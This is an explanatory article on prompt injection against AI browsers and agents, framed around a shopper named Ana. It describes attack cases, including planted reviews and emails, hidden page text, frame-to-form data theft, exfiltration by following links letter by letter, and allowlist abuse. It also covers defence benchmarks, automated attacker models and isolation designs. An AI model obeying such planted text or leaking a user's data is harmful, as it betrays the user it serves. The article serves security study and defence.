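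- *Checkability.* Could Ana find out that someone had tilted her answer? If she couldn't, competition has nothing to work on, and a verified program would leave her no better informed about its sources.
- *Concentration.* Do so many people rely on a few assistants that one fault harms them all at the same time? Using several products may help less than it seems. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compared four AI search systems with Google, found that on niche subjects the AI systems drew on a concentrated set of shared sources.

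## Can a model learn to ignore instructions in the pages it reads?

Models became much better at ignoring planted instructions during 2026, but because of the way text reaches a model, no provider can promise that it will ignore the next one.

### One stream of text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence contains everything in the context window, including Ana's request and the text of the shops' pages. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it has produced an answer or a command to click something.

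Providers use special markers to show which text came from them, which from the user and which from a tool such as the browser. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and a model gives them weight only as far as it was trained to. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how well models tell these parts apart. They found that a passage's style can influence a model more than its label. When a user's message included a passage written like a model's private reasoning, models such as the small gpt-oss-20b could treat it as their own reasoning and break rules they would otherwise have followed.

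Training a model to ignore every instruction outside Ana's request wouldn't work, because the model must follow some of them to help her. For example, a product page may require buyers to pick a colour before adding the headphones to the cart. But an attacker can also plant an instruction in a review. The model has to distinguish instructions that serve Ana's purpose from those that don't, and it can make mistakes.

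In 2024, Schneier compared the problem to one AT&T had in the 1960s, when its equipment took commands as tones on the same line that carried people's voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could make free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but people could keep finding new ones until the company moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier expects defences for language models to be similarly piecemeal. He also thinks separating commands from other text will be harder for a model, because it does its job by acting on text.

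### Why the fix for databases doesn't carry over

Web developers had a similar problem with databases, called SQL injection, and largely solved it. Suppose a shop's website pastes whatever a visitor types in the search box into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can change the command, perhaps making the database return every customer's address.

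The dependable fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the database the command with a blank where the search term belongs, and sends the term separately, as a value. The database parses the command before it fills in the term, so nothing in the term can change what the command does. If a visitor types SQL, the database searches for a product with that text as its name. The developer doesn't need to recognise the attack or have seen it before.

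In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, its technical director David C argues that security professionals who treat the two attacks as alike will choose the wrong defences. SQL treats data and instructions as different kinds of thing, he explains, while a model only predicts the next token. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by keeping data separate from instructions, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose designers can reduce the likelihood and the damage of an attack but can't remove the flaw. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

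He also expects a wave of attacks like the one SQL injection caused if companies build models into most of their software before they think about prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of break-ins before safer habits became normal.

Two weeks after that article, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", even though it was running an AI browser and had a commercial reason to be more reassuring. It added that the nature of the attack makes it difficult to offer "deterministic" guarantees, like those a parameterised query provides, and that it expected to work on the problem for years.

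OpenAI and the Centre therefore agree that there is no guarantee. Their statements don't establish how often attacks succeed, and that rate can become very low without reaching zero.

### Training a model to rank instructions

The most direct defence is to train the model to give instructions different weight according to their source. The provider's rules come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Text from a web page should have no authority of its own. In training, the model practises on many tasks that contain a planted, conflicting instruction, and it earns a reward when it resists the instruction and still finishes the original task. It has to finish the task because a model could otherwise resist every planted instruction by refusing to do anything.

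OpenAI tests its models against two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the provider's or developer's rules. In an indirect attack, the instruction comes from somebody else's content, as it would in Ana's case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives the defence's success rate as 99.99% against direct attacks. Against indirect attacks it was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that worked fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

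Newer models from the same company don't all do this well. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score that implies nearly fourteen times as many successful attacks on Sol as on Astra. Ana's risk depends on which model she is using, and she may not know which one that is. OpenAI's always-on dots run on Astra.

Developers can also help the model by marking untrusted text more clearly. David C cites work at Microsoft that found such marking makes injection harder, and says that even putting outside content between simple tags helps. These measures make the model more likely to judge correctly, but the defense still depends on its judgment.

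### Screening pages

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks text before the assistant acts on it. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan search results, web pages, emails and files for hidden instructions before they reach the part of Gemini that plans its actions. More checks follow while Gemini reads. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt, so it also uses a defence outside the model, which puts fixed limits on outgoing links.

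The simplest detectors look for known phrases. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A detector built on a language model handles rewording better, but it also needs protection from prompt injection, as Schneier pointed out in 2024.

Detectors also produce far more false alarms than real catches when attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose that one page in 100,000 carries a planted instruction, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless pages. Among 100,000 pages, it would probably catch the one attack but also flag about 100 harmless pages. A provider that blocked every flagged page would annoy its users far more often than it protected them, so providers have a reason to make the detector less sensitive.

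Safeguards added around a model can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic tested its Claude models in the browser against an automated attacker that adapted to its results and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked. The company's older safeguards lowered the rate to 7.6%, and improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for the older Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, which removed most of the gap between the two models.

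### Machines that look for attacks

Providers can only train a model on attacks they know about, so they have built models to find more. OpenAI described one such model, an automated attacker, in the post that contained its concession. The attacker writes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browsing assistant against it and returns a record of the assistant's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the instruction several times before settling on a version. It has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the assistant's full reasoning.

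In OpenAI's example, an attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the assistant to write an out-of-office reply, the assistant came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the assistant's model against attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacking model, trained alongside a varied group of defending models so that each side had to keep up with the other. In scenarios it hadn't trained on, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. It could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. Defences that looked strong against a fixed list of attacks have often failed once the attacker could learn from each attempt and try again.

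The training that followed seems to have worked. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that the newer model hadn't become safer just by refusing more requests.

These scores need some caution, though, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. They don't measure how well a model would resist an unfamiliar attacker with different methods.

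### What the tests report

Gray Swan, a security firm, provides something closer to an outside test, using attacks collected from contests to test models from several companies. According to OpenAI, Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks in coding, computer use and tool use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

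The same model stopped 99.79% of attacks in one test and had an 8.5% failure rate in another. The results are compatible because the first test measured single attempts by an attacker related to the one used in the model's training, while the second gave outside attackers fifteen attempts at each scenario.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did better on a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on it succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within fifteen attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in that comparison was 20.0%, but OpenAI reported 27.0% for the same model. The attacks or the settings must have differed, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't establish that Astra is four times as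 vulnerable.

Results for browsing alone vary even more. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5's predecessor, gives separate rates for coding and browsing. In coding, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. In the browser, the rate was about 31% before safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the largest gains in agent safety were in prompt injection, including in browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the system card's browser figure as 0% across 129 scenarios.

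| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser; automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser; professional testers, 129 web environments kept out of training | About 31% before safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser; 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use and tool use; 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |

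The difference between 8% and 31% in the first two rows is not good evidence of a decline. The later test used professional human attackers and different environments, which may account for much of the difference.

It is impressive that no attack succeeded, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true success rate is zero. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a model would still get through all 129 without a successful attack about one time in twenty. The scenarios also cover only what the testers thought of, and criminals may think of something else.

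Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator working for Anthropic, attacked Anthropic's coding assistant 720 times with its automatic safety check switched on, and no attack succeeded against the three newest models. Within weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he says works 80% of the time. He got the assistant to unpack a downloaded archive and then run code that used a file hidden in the archive. The assistant never obeyed a malicious instruction, so strictly speaking this wasn't prompt injection, and a perfect score on prompt injection would not have protected the user.

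The test in Astra's system card closest to Ana's situation is a simulated browsing task. The model could come across a message board filled with posts urging it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time. Astra used the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would misbehave on the real web.

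Google has focused on realistic testing. Its *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of imitation websites on which engineers can repeatedly test Chrome's browsing assistant without harming anyone. The assistant enters a real address, and the test system secretly sends it to the copy, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attacks against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and benefits from alarming results, but its claim, if true, also implies that every other known benchmark had failed to break that model.

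Academic tests can produce much worse results than the providers' own. Iqbal put attacks into 1,091 real web pages, and 73.1% of the attacks got past a conventional planner, the part of an assistant that decides what to do next. A provider's product would have extra safeguards around the planner, and a stronger model might do better, but the gap between 73% and zero shows how much the results depend on what people choose to test.

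### From one attempt to many

A success rate for a single attack says little about a year of use. Let *p* be the chance that one planted instruction works, and *k* the number of them that an assistant meets. Each one fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model fails on 1% of attacks, and each attack is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. If it fails on 0.1%, the chance is 9.5%. To keep the chance below 1%, the model would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000 attacks. Astra's internal rate of 0.21% would give 19%, although those attacks came from a machine trained to write them and most planted text is probably cruder.

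The number *k* is how many hostile instructions the assistant reads, not how many pages. If Ana's assistant reads 10,000 pages in a year and only one carries an attack, *k* is 1, and a failure rate of 0.1% leaves her fairly safe. Attacks do appear on live pages, but a person who shops at a few large stores may meet hardly any. If the assistant is connected to her email, an attacker can choose *k*, because anyone who knows her address can send her a hundred emails. An assistant that starts work when a message arrives will read them all.

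That attacker may still fail. Willison describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his OpenClaw assistant by email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally good, that record would imply a success rate below about 0.05%. They probably weren't, since many people will have tried the same ideas. The assistant also had explicit instructions not to reveal secrets or run commands because of anything in an email. Willison considers the result a sign that the labs' training works, but he still wouldn't use an assistant where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

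### Are the attempts independent?

We can check the formula against published tests that used repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's rates for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The last column shows the rate the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

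| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Observed | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The observed rate is lower than the formula predicts in every case, and the gap is widest after many attempts. This is probably because some attacks work on a model almost always and others almost never, which an average hides. In an extreme case, a model might always fall for one attack in a hundred and always resist the other ninety-nine. Its average rate would be 1%, so the formula would give an attacker a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. But an attacker who kept repeating one of the ninety-nine would never succeed.

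This helps a person whose assistant keeps encountering the same ineffective attack, but hurts everyone whose assistant encounters one that works. The expected number of successful attacks across all users stays the same, but they come in clusters.

Real attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from failed attempts. Someone who sees that a planted review had no effect can rewrite it, and the next version may have a better chance. Providers, in turn, can train against an attack once they notice it, or spot an attacker who is still practising. David C recommends that companies log an assistant's failed actions, because attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right. The formula assumes that *p* is constant, but both sides are trying to change it, so the formula is best used to show why a rate that sounds tiny may not be.

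### Would people do better?

People fall for scams too, so a fair test would be to show the same pages to people and assistants and see whether the assistants are easier to fool.

A study by Anthropic partly addresses this question. As Willison describes it, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding assistant that regularly asked them to approve its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and Anthropic says its automatic check would have blocked 89% of those commands. The company published the figures to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

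The study measured how carefully people read the tenth or twentieth request in a row, not how easily they believe a scam. Paid testers may also care less about damage than people whose own files are at risk. The study is decent evidence that human approval is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that an assistant would recognise a fake shop more often than Ana would.

Some attacks work only on assistants because people can't see the instructions. Brave asked Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets AI agents browse the web, to summarise a page containing hidden text. The agent followed the text and submitted the conversation so far to a form on another site. Brave reported the test to Mozilla in May 2026, and Mozilla fixed the flaw before Brave published it.

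In a reply to a reader of his 2024 essay, Schneier wrote that it matters both how often human and AI assistants make mistakes and whether they make the same kinds, because people have had millennia to get used to human mistakes. A bank that phones about an unusual payment relies on that experience when it expects the customer to notice that something is wrong. If Ana's assistant obeyed an instruction she never saw, she may have no idea what the bank is asking about.

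## Do AI browsers still keep websites apart?

Suppose Ana opens an attacker's web page that displays her bank's site in a frame, a window within the page. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's scripts from reading the frame's contents, but Ana can read them, and in some AI browsers the assistant can too.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe what can happen when Ana asks the assistant to summarise the page. The attacker has planted text telling assistants to include the framed content in any summary and to enter the summary in a form on the page. The assistant copies her balance into the form, which submits itself to the attacker. The browser has enforced the policy correctly throughout, because no script has read anything from another origin. The assistant itself read the balance on one site and wrote it on another.

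This version works only if the bank lets other sites show its pages in a frame, and frames on the modern web rarely contain secrets. An attack from inside the frame is more realistic. Ana's mail page might have an advertisement in a frame, and it could contain instructions for the assistant to type a summary of the whole page into the advertisement's form.

Where the assistant has this much access, the separation between sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

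### The Washington tests

To find out which assistants had that access, Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test pages about a fictional Alice. They wrote on an outer page that she likes cats, and on a page from a different domain framed inside it that she likes horses. An assistant that mentioned horses when asked about Alice's animals had read across the boundary. If an assistant didn't do what they asked, they tried at least three times in new chats. An assistant may still be able to do more than it did in these tests, since a refusal may come from the model's training and not from the browser's design.

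| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types on a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Leo in Brave | No | With permission | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No |
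| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No |

The four browsers at the top of the table could both read a frame from another site and type on a page, which is what the theft requires. On Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner got the outer page to steal from the frame and the frame to steal from the outer page. They had no working injection on Chrome, Claude or Comet, where the assistants refused when asked to do whatever a page instructed. But the researchers weren't trying to write sophisticated attacks, so the refusals are weak evidence of how the three would fare against one.

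Claude in Chrome, a browser extension with access to every site, had the unusual ability to run its own scripts in any page or frame. In a demonstration, Claude followed instructions in a frame and changed the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed that it should follow them. Claude and Atlas in agent mode could also read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

The safer browsers varied in strictness. Copilot was the only assistant that read tabs from other sites without asking, but it couldn't type, so a hostile page couldn't directly make it fill in a form. Firefox sent text to the model only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page, and it showed the user exactly what it had sent.

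Late in the tests, Comet listed animals from many of the pages the researchers had visited earlier. It got them from its chat history, not from the open tabs. Information can cross between sites this way without any planted instruction. Suppose Ana visits a fake bank page that gives a false phone number. The assistant might identify the page as a scam, but if she asks for her bank's number later, it may no longer have a record of where the stored number came from.

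### What the vendors did

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. They say that Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and that OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to the paper, Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox hadn't replied, but the University of Washington says that Perplexity declined. The project page lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied, probably because Firefox was named by mistake instead of Perplexity among the vendors that declined.

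OpenAI's reason is fair if the flaw in question is the injection itself, because the Atlas demonstration used simplified planted text. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner were asking what still protects the user after an injection works. OpenAI needs an answer to that question, since it says itself that no one is likely to stop every injection.

In December 2025, before the tests, Parker described Google's proposal, "Agent Origin Sets", two lists of sites that Chrome makes for each task. The assistant may only read the sites on one list, but it may also click and type on those on the other. A separate checking program, which doesn't see untrusted page content, decides which sites are relevant. If Ana is buying headphones, her bank shouldn't be on either list, and Chrome wouldn't show the model even an embedded frame from an unlisted site.

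Google's first version tracked only the sites where the assistant could act, which may be why Gemini still read frames from other sites when the researchers tested it a few weeks later. The full design would greatly reduce the number of sites an attacker could reach. But a task that needs both Ana's mail and a shop puts both on the lists, so data could still pass from the mail to the shop. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well that process withstands malicious input.

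### Usefulness and isolation

Firefox had the fewest risks and the fewest abilities of the seven. It could summarise a headphone review for Ana, but it couldn't compare reviews in two tabs or put anything in a cart. Roesner and Kohlbrenner think that designs like this severely limit an assistant's usefulness, while designs that let it act like a human user undermine decades of work on browser security. In the paper, they recommend that people avoid AI browsers for now.

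The paper doesn't measure usefulness, so its evidence for the trade-off is a comparison of features in seven products at one moment. Browser developers have also resolved similar trade-offs. When they began to run different sites in separate processes, so that a fault in one couldn't expose the others, searching for a word on a page stopped working across frames. They rebuilt the search to work across frames without leaking information between processes.

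An assistant is harder to rebuild this way. A word search needs only one narrow kind of access, which its developers knew in advance. Ana can ask an assistant for anything, and many of her requests involve moving information from one site to another, such as adding a delivery date from her mail to her calendar.

### Four zones and four kinds of leak

The assistant can also leak data without a frame. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by a security firm that attacked several AI browsers, divides the system into four trust zones. They are the chat, including its history; the outside servers that run the model; the sites that the user visits, each of which counts separately; and the rest of the internet, including attackers. The firm then names four ways in which data can cross between zones when it shouldn't:

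- *Injection* brings an outsider's text into the chat.
- *Context in* brings private data from one of the user's sites into the chat.
- *Reverse context in* uses the chat to change something on the user's sites, such as which account they are logged in to.
- *Context out* sends data from the chat to the outside.

Injection alone can deceive a user. The firm planted text that made an assistant say Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Stealing data from another site takes injection, context in and context out together, the same combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In another attack, a malicious page made the assistant log the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then type private information. A rule that only stopped data from leaving wouldn't have blocked the login.

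Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether the vendors have since fixed these flaws.

The firm's main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to the assistant. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content had entered the chat. If the list were empty, the assistant could send requests anywhere. If it held one site, the assistant could send requests only to that site. If it held two or more, the assistant could send none, because nobody could tell which site had influenced the model. The rule is simple and doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it would make the assistant much less useful to Ana. The firm would count a web search as content from several sites, so the rule, read literally, would let the assistant search for headphones but not open any of the shops it found.

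### Leaks with and without an attacker

Neither Trail of Bits nor the Washington researchers measured how often these leaks happen. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark for measuring this that consists mostly of imitation websites. Ten kinds of site contain private information, such as banking, email and pharmacy pages, and five could receive it: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms.

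In a typical run, the assistant does an errand on a private page, such as checking an order. The user then opens a Reddit post and asks the assistant to write a reply. The post contains planted instructions to reveal details from the private page, which are still in the assistant's context window. The run counts as a violation only if the assistant writes the exact data the attacker wanted.

The researchers tested five AI browsers, using six models in all. Three were open source (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS), and the other two were Comet and Atlas. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so each combination of private and receiving site got only three runs. The published counts add up to data leaks in 99 of 150 runs for Atlas, 92 of 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100 of 150 for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results came out in June 2026, about four months after the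 Washington tests. Any changes OpenAI and Perplexity may have made in the meantime hadn't stopped this kind of transfer.

Leak rates depended heavily on the receiving site. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked data to Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private page, and in 81% of runs for the other. Its rates on Reddit ranged from 3% to 42%. The difference may come from the task, since the attacker controlled the entire form and filling in a form normally involves supplying personal details. When another model repeatedly rewrote the planted text to make it more effective, the Reddit rates rose to 31–73%.

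Imitation pages could have made the assistants easier to fool, but a smaller test on saved copies of real pages gave similar results. The models' age matters more, because none of the six was among the newest of late 2026, which resist planted text much better. The rates measured under attack are therefore probably higher than they would be for current products.

Better resistance to injection wouldn't prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In the benchmark's tests of these leaks, a page from one site contained a frame from another, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box. Private data from the frame ended up in the text box in every run, with all three models tested.

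That 100% is less alarming than it looks, because the assistant was following the user's request to summarize everything on the page. The set-up also needs a site that displays private information inside another site's page, which is uncommon. When the assistant visited the two sites one after the other, with no planted text, Wang and colleagues saw no leaks. They also tried five detectors that look for planted text, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. One missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of harmless ones, depending on the site. These detectors also can't catch leaks that happen without an attacker, because those involve no planted text.

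### Labelling data by origin

Wang and colleagues then built a defence, SOPGuard, into BrowserOS. It labels everything the assistant reads with its origin. Suppose Ana's assistant reads her order history and calculates her monthly spending. No page contains that figure, but it gets the shop's label because it came from the shop's data. If the assistant then tries to type the figure into a Reddit comment, SOPGuard pauses because the label doesn't match Reddit's origin. A pop-up names the two sites, and Ana can approve or deny the transfer.

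The difficult part is deciding which sites a new piece of text came from. SOPGuard asks the model which earlier pieces of data went into the text. Labeling the text with every site in the chat would be more cautious, but then an assistant that had visited a shop would need permission to answer an email using only that email. In tests with two to ten sites, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 identified the right set of origins almost perfectly, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

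With SOPGuard on, the violation rate in SOPBench fell to 0.00, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how many tasks the browser completed, although five runs of each test could easily miss a small difference. SOPGuard also makes the assistant more expensive to run because the model does the labelling, but they don't say how much more expensive.

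### What the zero leaves out

The violation rate is zero partly because of how Wang and colleagues define a violation. If Ana approves a transfer, they treat it as her own decision, like copying and pasting, so the rate would be zero even if she approved every request without reading it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research which found that people don't reliably notice warnings and that frequent requests make them less careful.

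The labels also depend on a model that has read the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues tested attacks designed to make the model lose track of where the data came from. Handwritten attacks made almost no difference, while automated ones raised the violation rate slightly but needed many more attempts. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

SOPBench also counts only text that the assistant writes on a page, so it would miss some of Trail of Bits' attacks, in which the data left inside a web address that the assistant opened. It never treats a transfer within one site as a violation, however harmful. Trail of Bits used a direct message on Instagram to steal information from the recipient's own Instagram account. Where the assistant could write in the chat, it could send the information back to the attacker there, and the data would have had the right label at every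 step.

In an outside test, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026, *SPIDES*) tried SOPGuard on 28 imitation websites with 56 attacks. Half of the attacks aimed at an unauthorised action, such as a purchase, and 26 stayed within one site. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Many were outside SOPGuard's scope, since it checks only whether data moves between sites. This narrower scope also explains why it interrupted users only about once in every five completed tasks.

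Several of these researchers work at Microsoft, and they were comparing SOPGuard with a defence of their own. They also assumed a worst case in which the attacker dictates the model's output as soon as the model has read untrusted text. The percentages therefore measure how much SOPGuard stops by itself, and real attacks would succeed less often. Under this assumption, attacks that relied on planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 97.6% of the time with no defence and 59.2% with SOPGuard. With Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 58.0% and 54.8%, so SOPGuard added very little.

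Zverev and colleagues argue that the same-origin policy is the wrong rule for an assistant. It permits a leak into a public comment on the same site, yet it treats ordinary requests as suspicious, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app. Of their 56 ordinary tasks, 22 required moving data between sites. Confirmations let such tasks go ahead, but Ana has to judge each transfer herself.

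### When the browser has a bug

All of these tests assume that the browser itself works as designed. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, drops that assumption. It examines two open-source AI browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions, supposing that an attacker's page has already exploited a bug to run its own code in the process that displays it. In an ordinary browser, that process holds only one site, so the damage is usually limited to that site.

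The AI browsers and extensions kept the assistant in a separate process, but the process that displayed the page could send it messages. The assistant's process didn't check whether an instruction came from the user, so in all nine products the attacker could forge one that the assistant would treat as Ana's own request. Training a model to distrust web pages wouldn't help, because the forged instruction doesn't arrive as part of a page.

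This attack takes far more skill than planting a line in a review. Still, Lee and colleagues count, on average, at least one Chrome bug that would make it possible every two months between 2023 and 2025. Google fixes such bugs in Chrome, but companies that build browsers on the same code must add the fixes themselves, and Trail of Bits found that many AI browsers were weeks or months behind.

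## Can the software around the model limit the harm?

Security engineers often assume that some part of a system will fail, and they build the rest so that the failure does little damage. For an assistant, this means putting the limits in ordinary code outside the model, which doesn't take instructions from text on a web page. A planted review might mislead the model into treating mail forwarding to a stranger as something the user wants. If the program around the model has no way to send mail during a shopping task, the model can't forward it.

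### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The operating system let the compiler write to a protected system folder so it could keep usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. One user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place to save its debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

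The compiler followed its instructions, and the operating system correctly checked that the compiler had permission to write there. But the system never checked whose request the compiler was carrying out. A shop has the same problem with Ana's assistant. It accepts the order because it comes from her logged-in session, whether the idea came from Ana or from a review. As Iqbal points out, text on a web page cannot send a request itself. It can only cause one by getting an assistant to send it.

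Hardy's remedy was to pass the permission along with the file name. Computer scientists call a permission that programs can pass this way a capability. The user could then have given the compiler only the permissions the user already had, and the billing file would have been safe. This is harder to arrange for an assistant, because a sentence in the context window arrives without permissions and often without a reliable record of who wrote it.

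### Rules of thumb

The simplest way to limit the harm is to avoid giving an assistant dangerous combinations of abilities, such as the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, even access to email exposes an assistant to untrusted content, since anyone can email the user. Data can also leave without the assistant sending a message. If its reply includes an image, the browser fetches the image from a web address, and an attacker who chooses the address can put stolen data at the end of it.

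Willison thinks the third ability is by far the easiest to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began to reach personal accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Willison approves of it because it enforces the limits with fixed rules, not a model that an attacker could fool. But OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode isn't for everyone and makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful, and Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

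Fixed rules can also have gaps. Claude's chat assistant could only open web addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, so an attacker couldn't make it visit an address with stolen data attached. Ayush Paul found that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the assistant spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic's Cowork product could contact only a list of approved domains, but the list included Anthropic's own domain, which PromptArmor used to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. An attacker can exploit a gap like this every time, while a model lapses only occasionally, but the provider can close the gap with one change. Anthropic closed the one Paul found by stopping the assistant from following links on the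 pages it fetches, which also makes it harder for the assistant to explore legitimate sites.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison wrote about in his *Prompt injection* series (2025), is a little broader. Under the rule, an unsupervised assistant should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Because the third includes deleting and buying, the rule partly addresses Kingsbury's objection that an assistant can do serious damage without leaking anything.

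Ana's purchase needs all three, because the assistant reads strangers' reviews, uses her shop account and places an order. Under Meta's rule, it could do this with her approval, so her safety would depend on how well she checks what she approves.

Neither rule helps much when a person builds an assistant from several companies' tools. Willison says that no vendor can protect users who combine the three abilities themselves.

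### CaMeL: planning without reading

A more ambitious design lets an assistant have all three abilities but separates the part that makes decisions from the part that reads outside content. Willison proposed the basic version, the Dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. A privileged model decides what to do based on the user's request but never receives web pages or emails. A quarantined model reads those but has no tools. When a task requires a summary of an email, the privileged model receives a placeholder for the summary. It can then have the program display the summary to the user without receiving the text itself.

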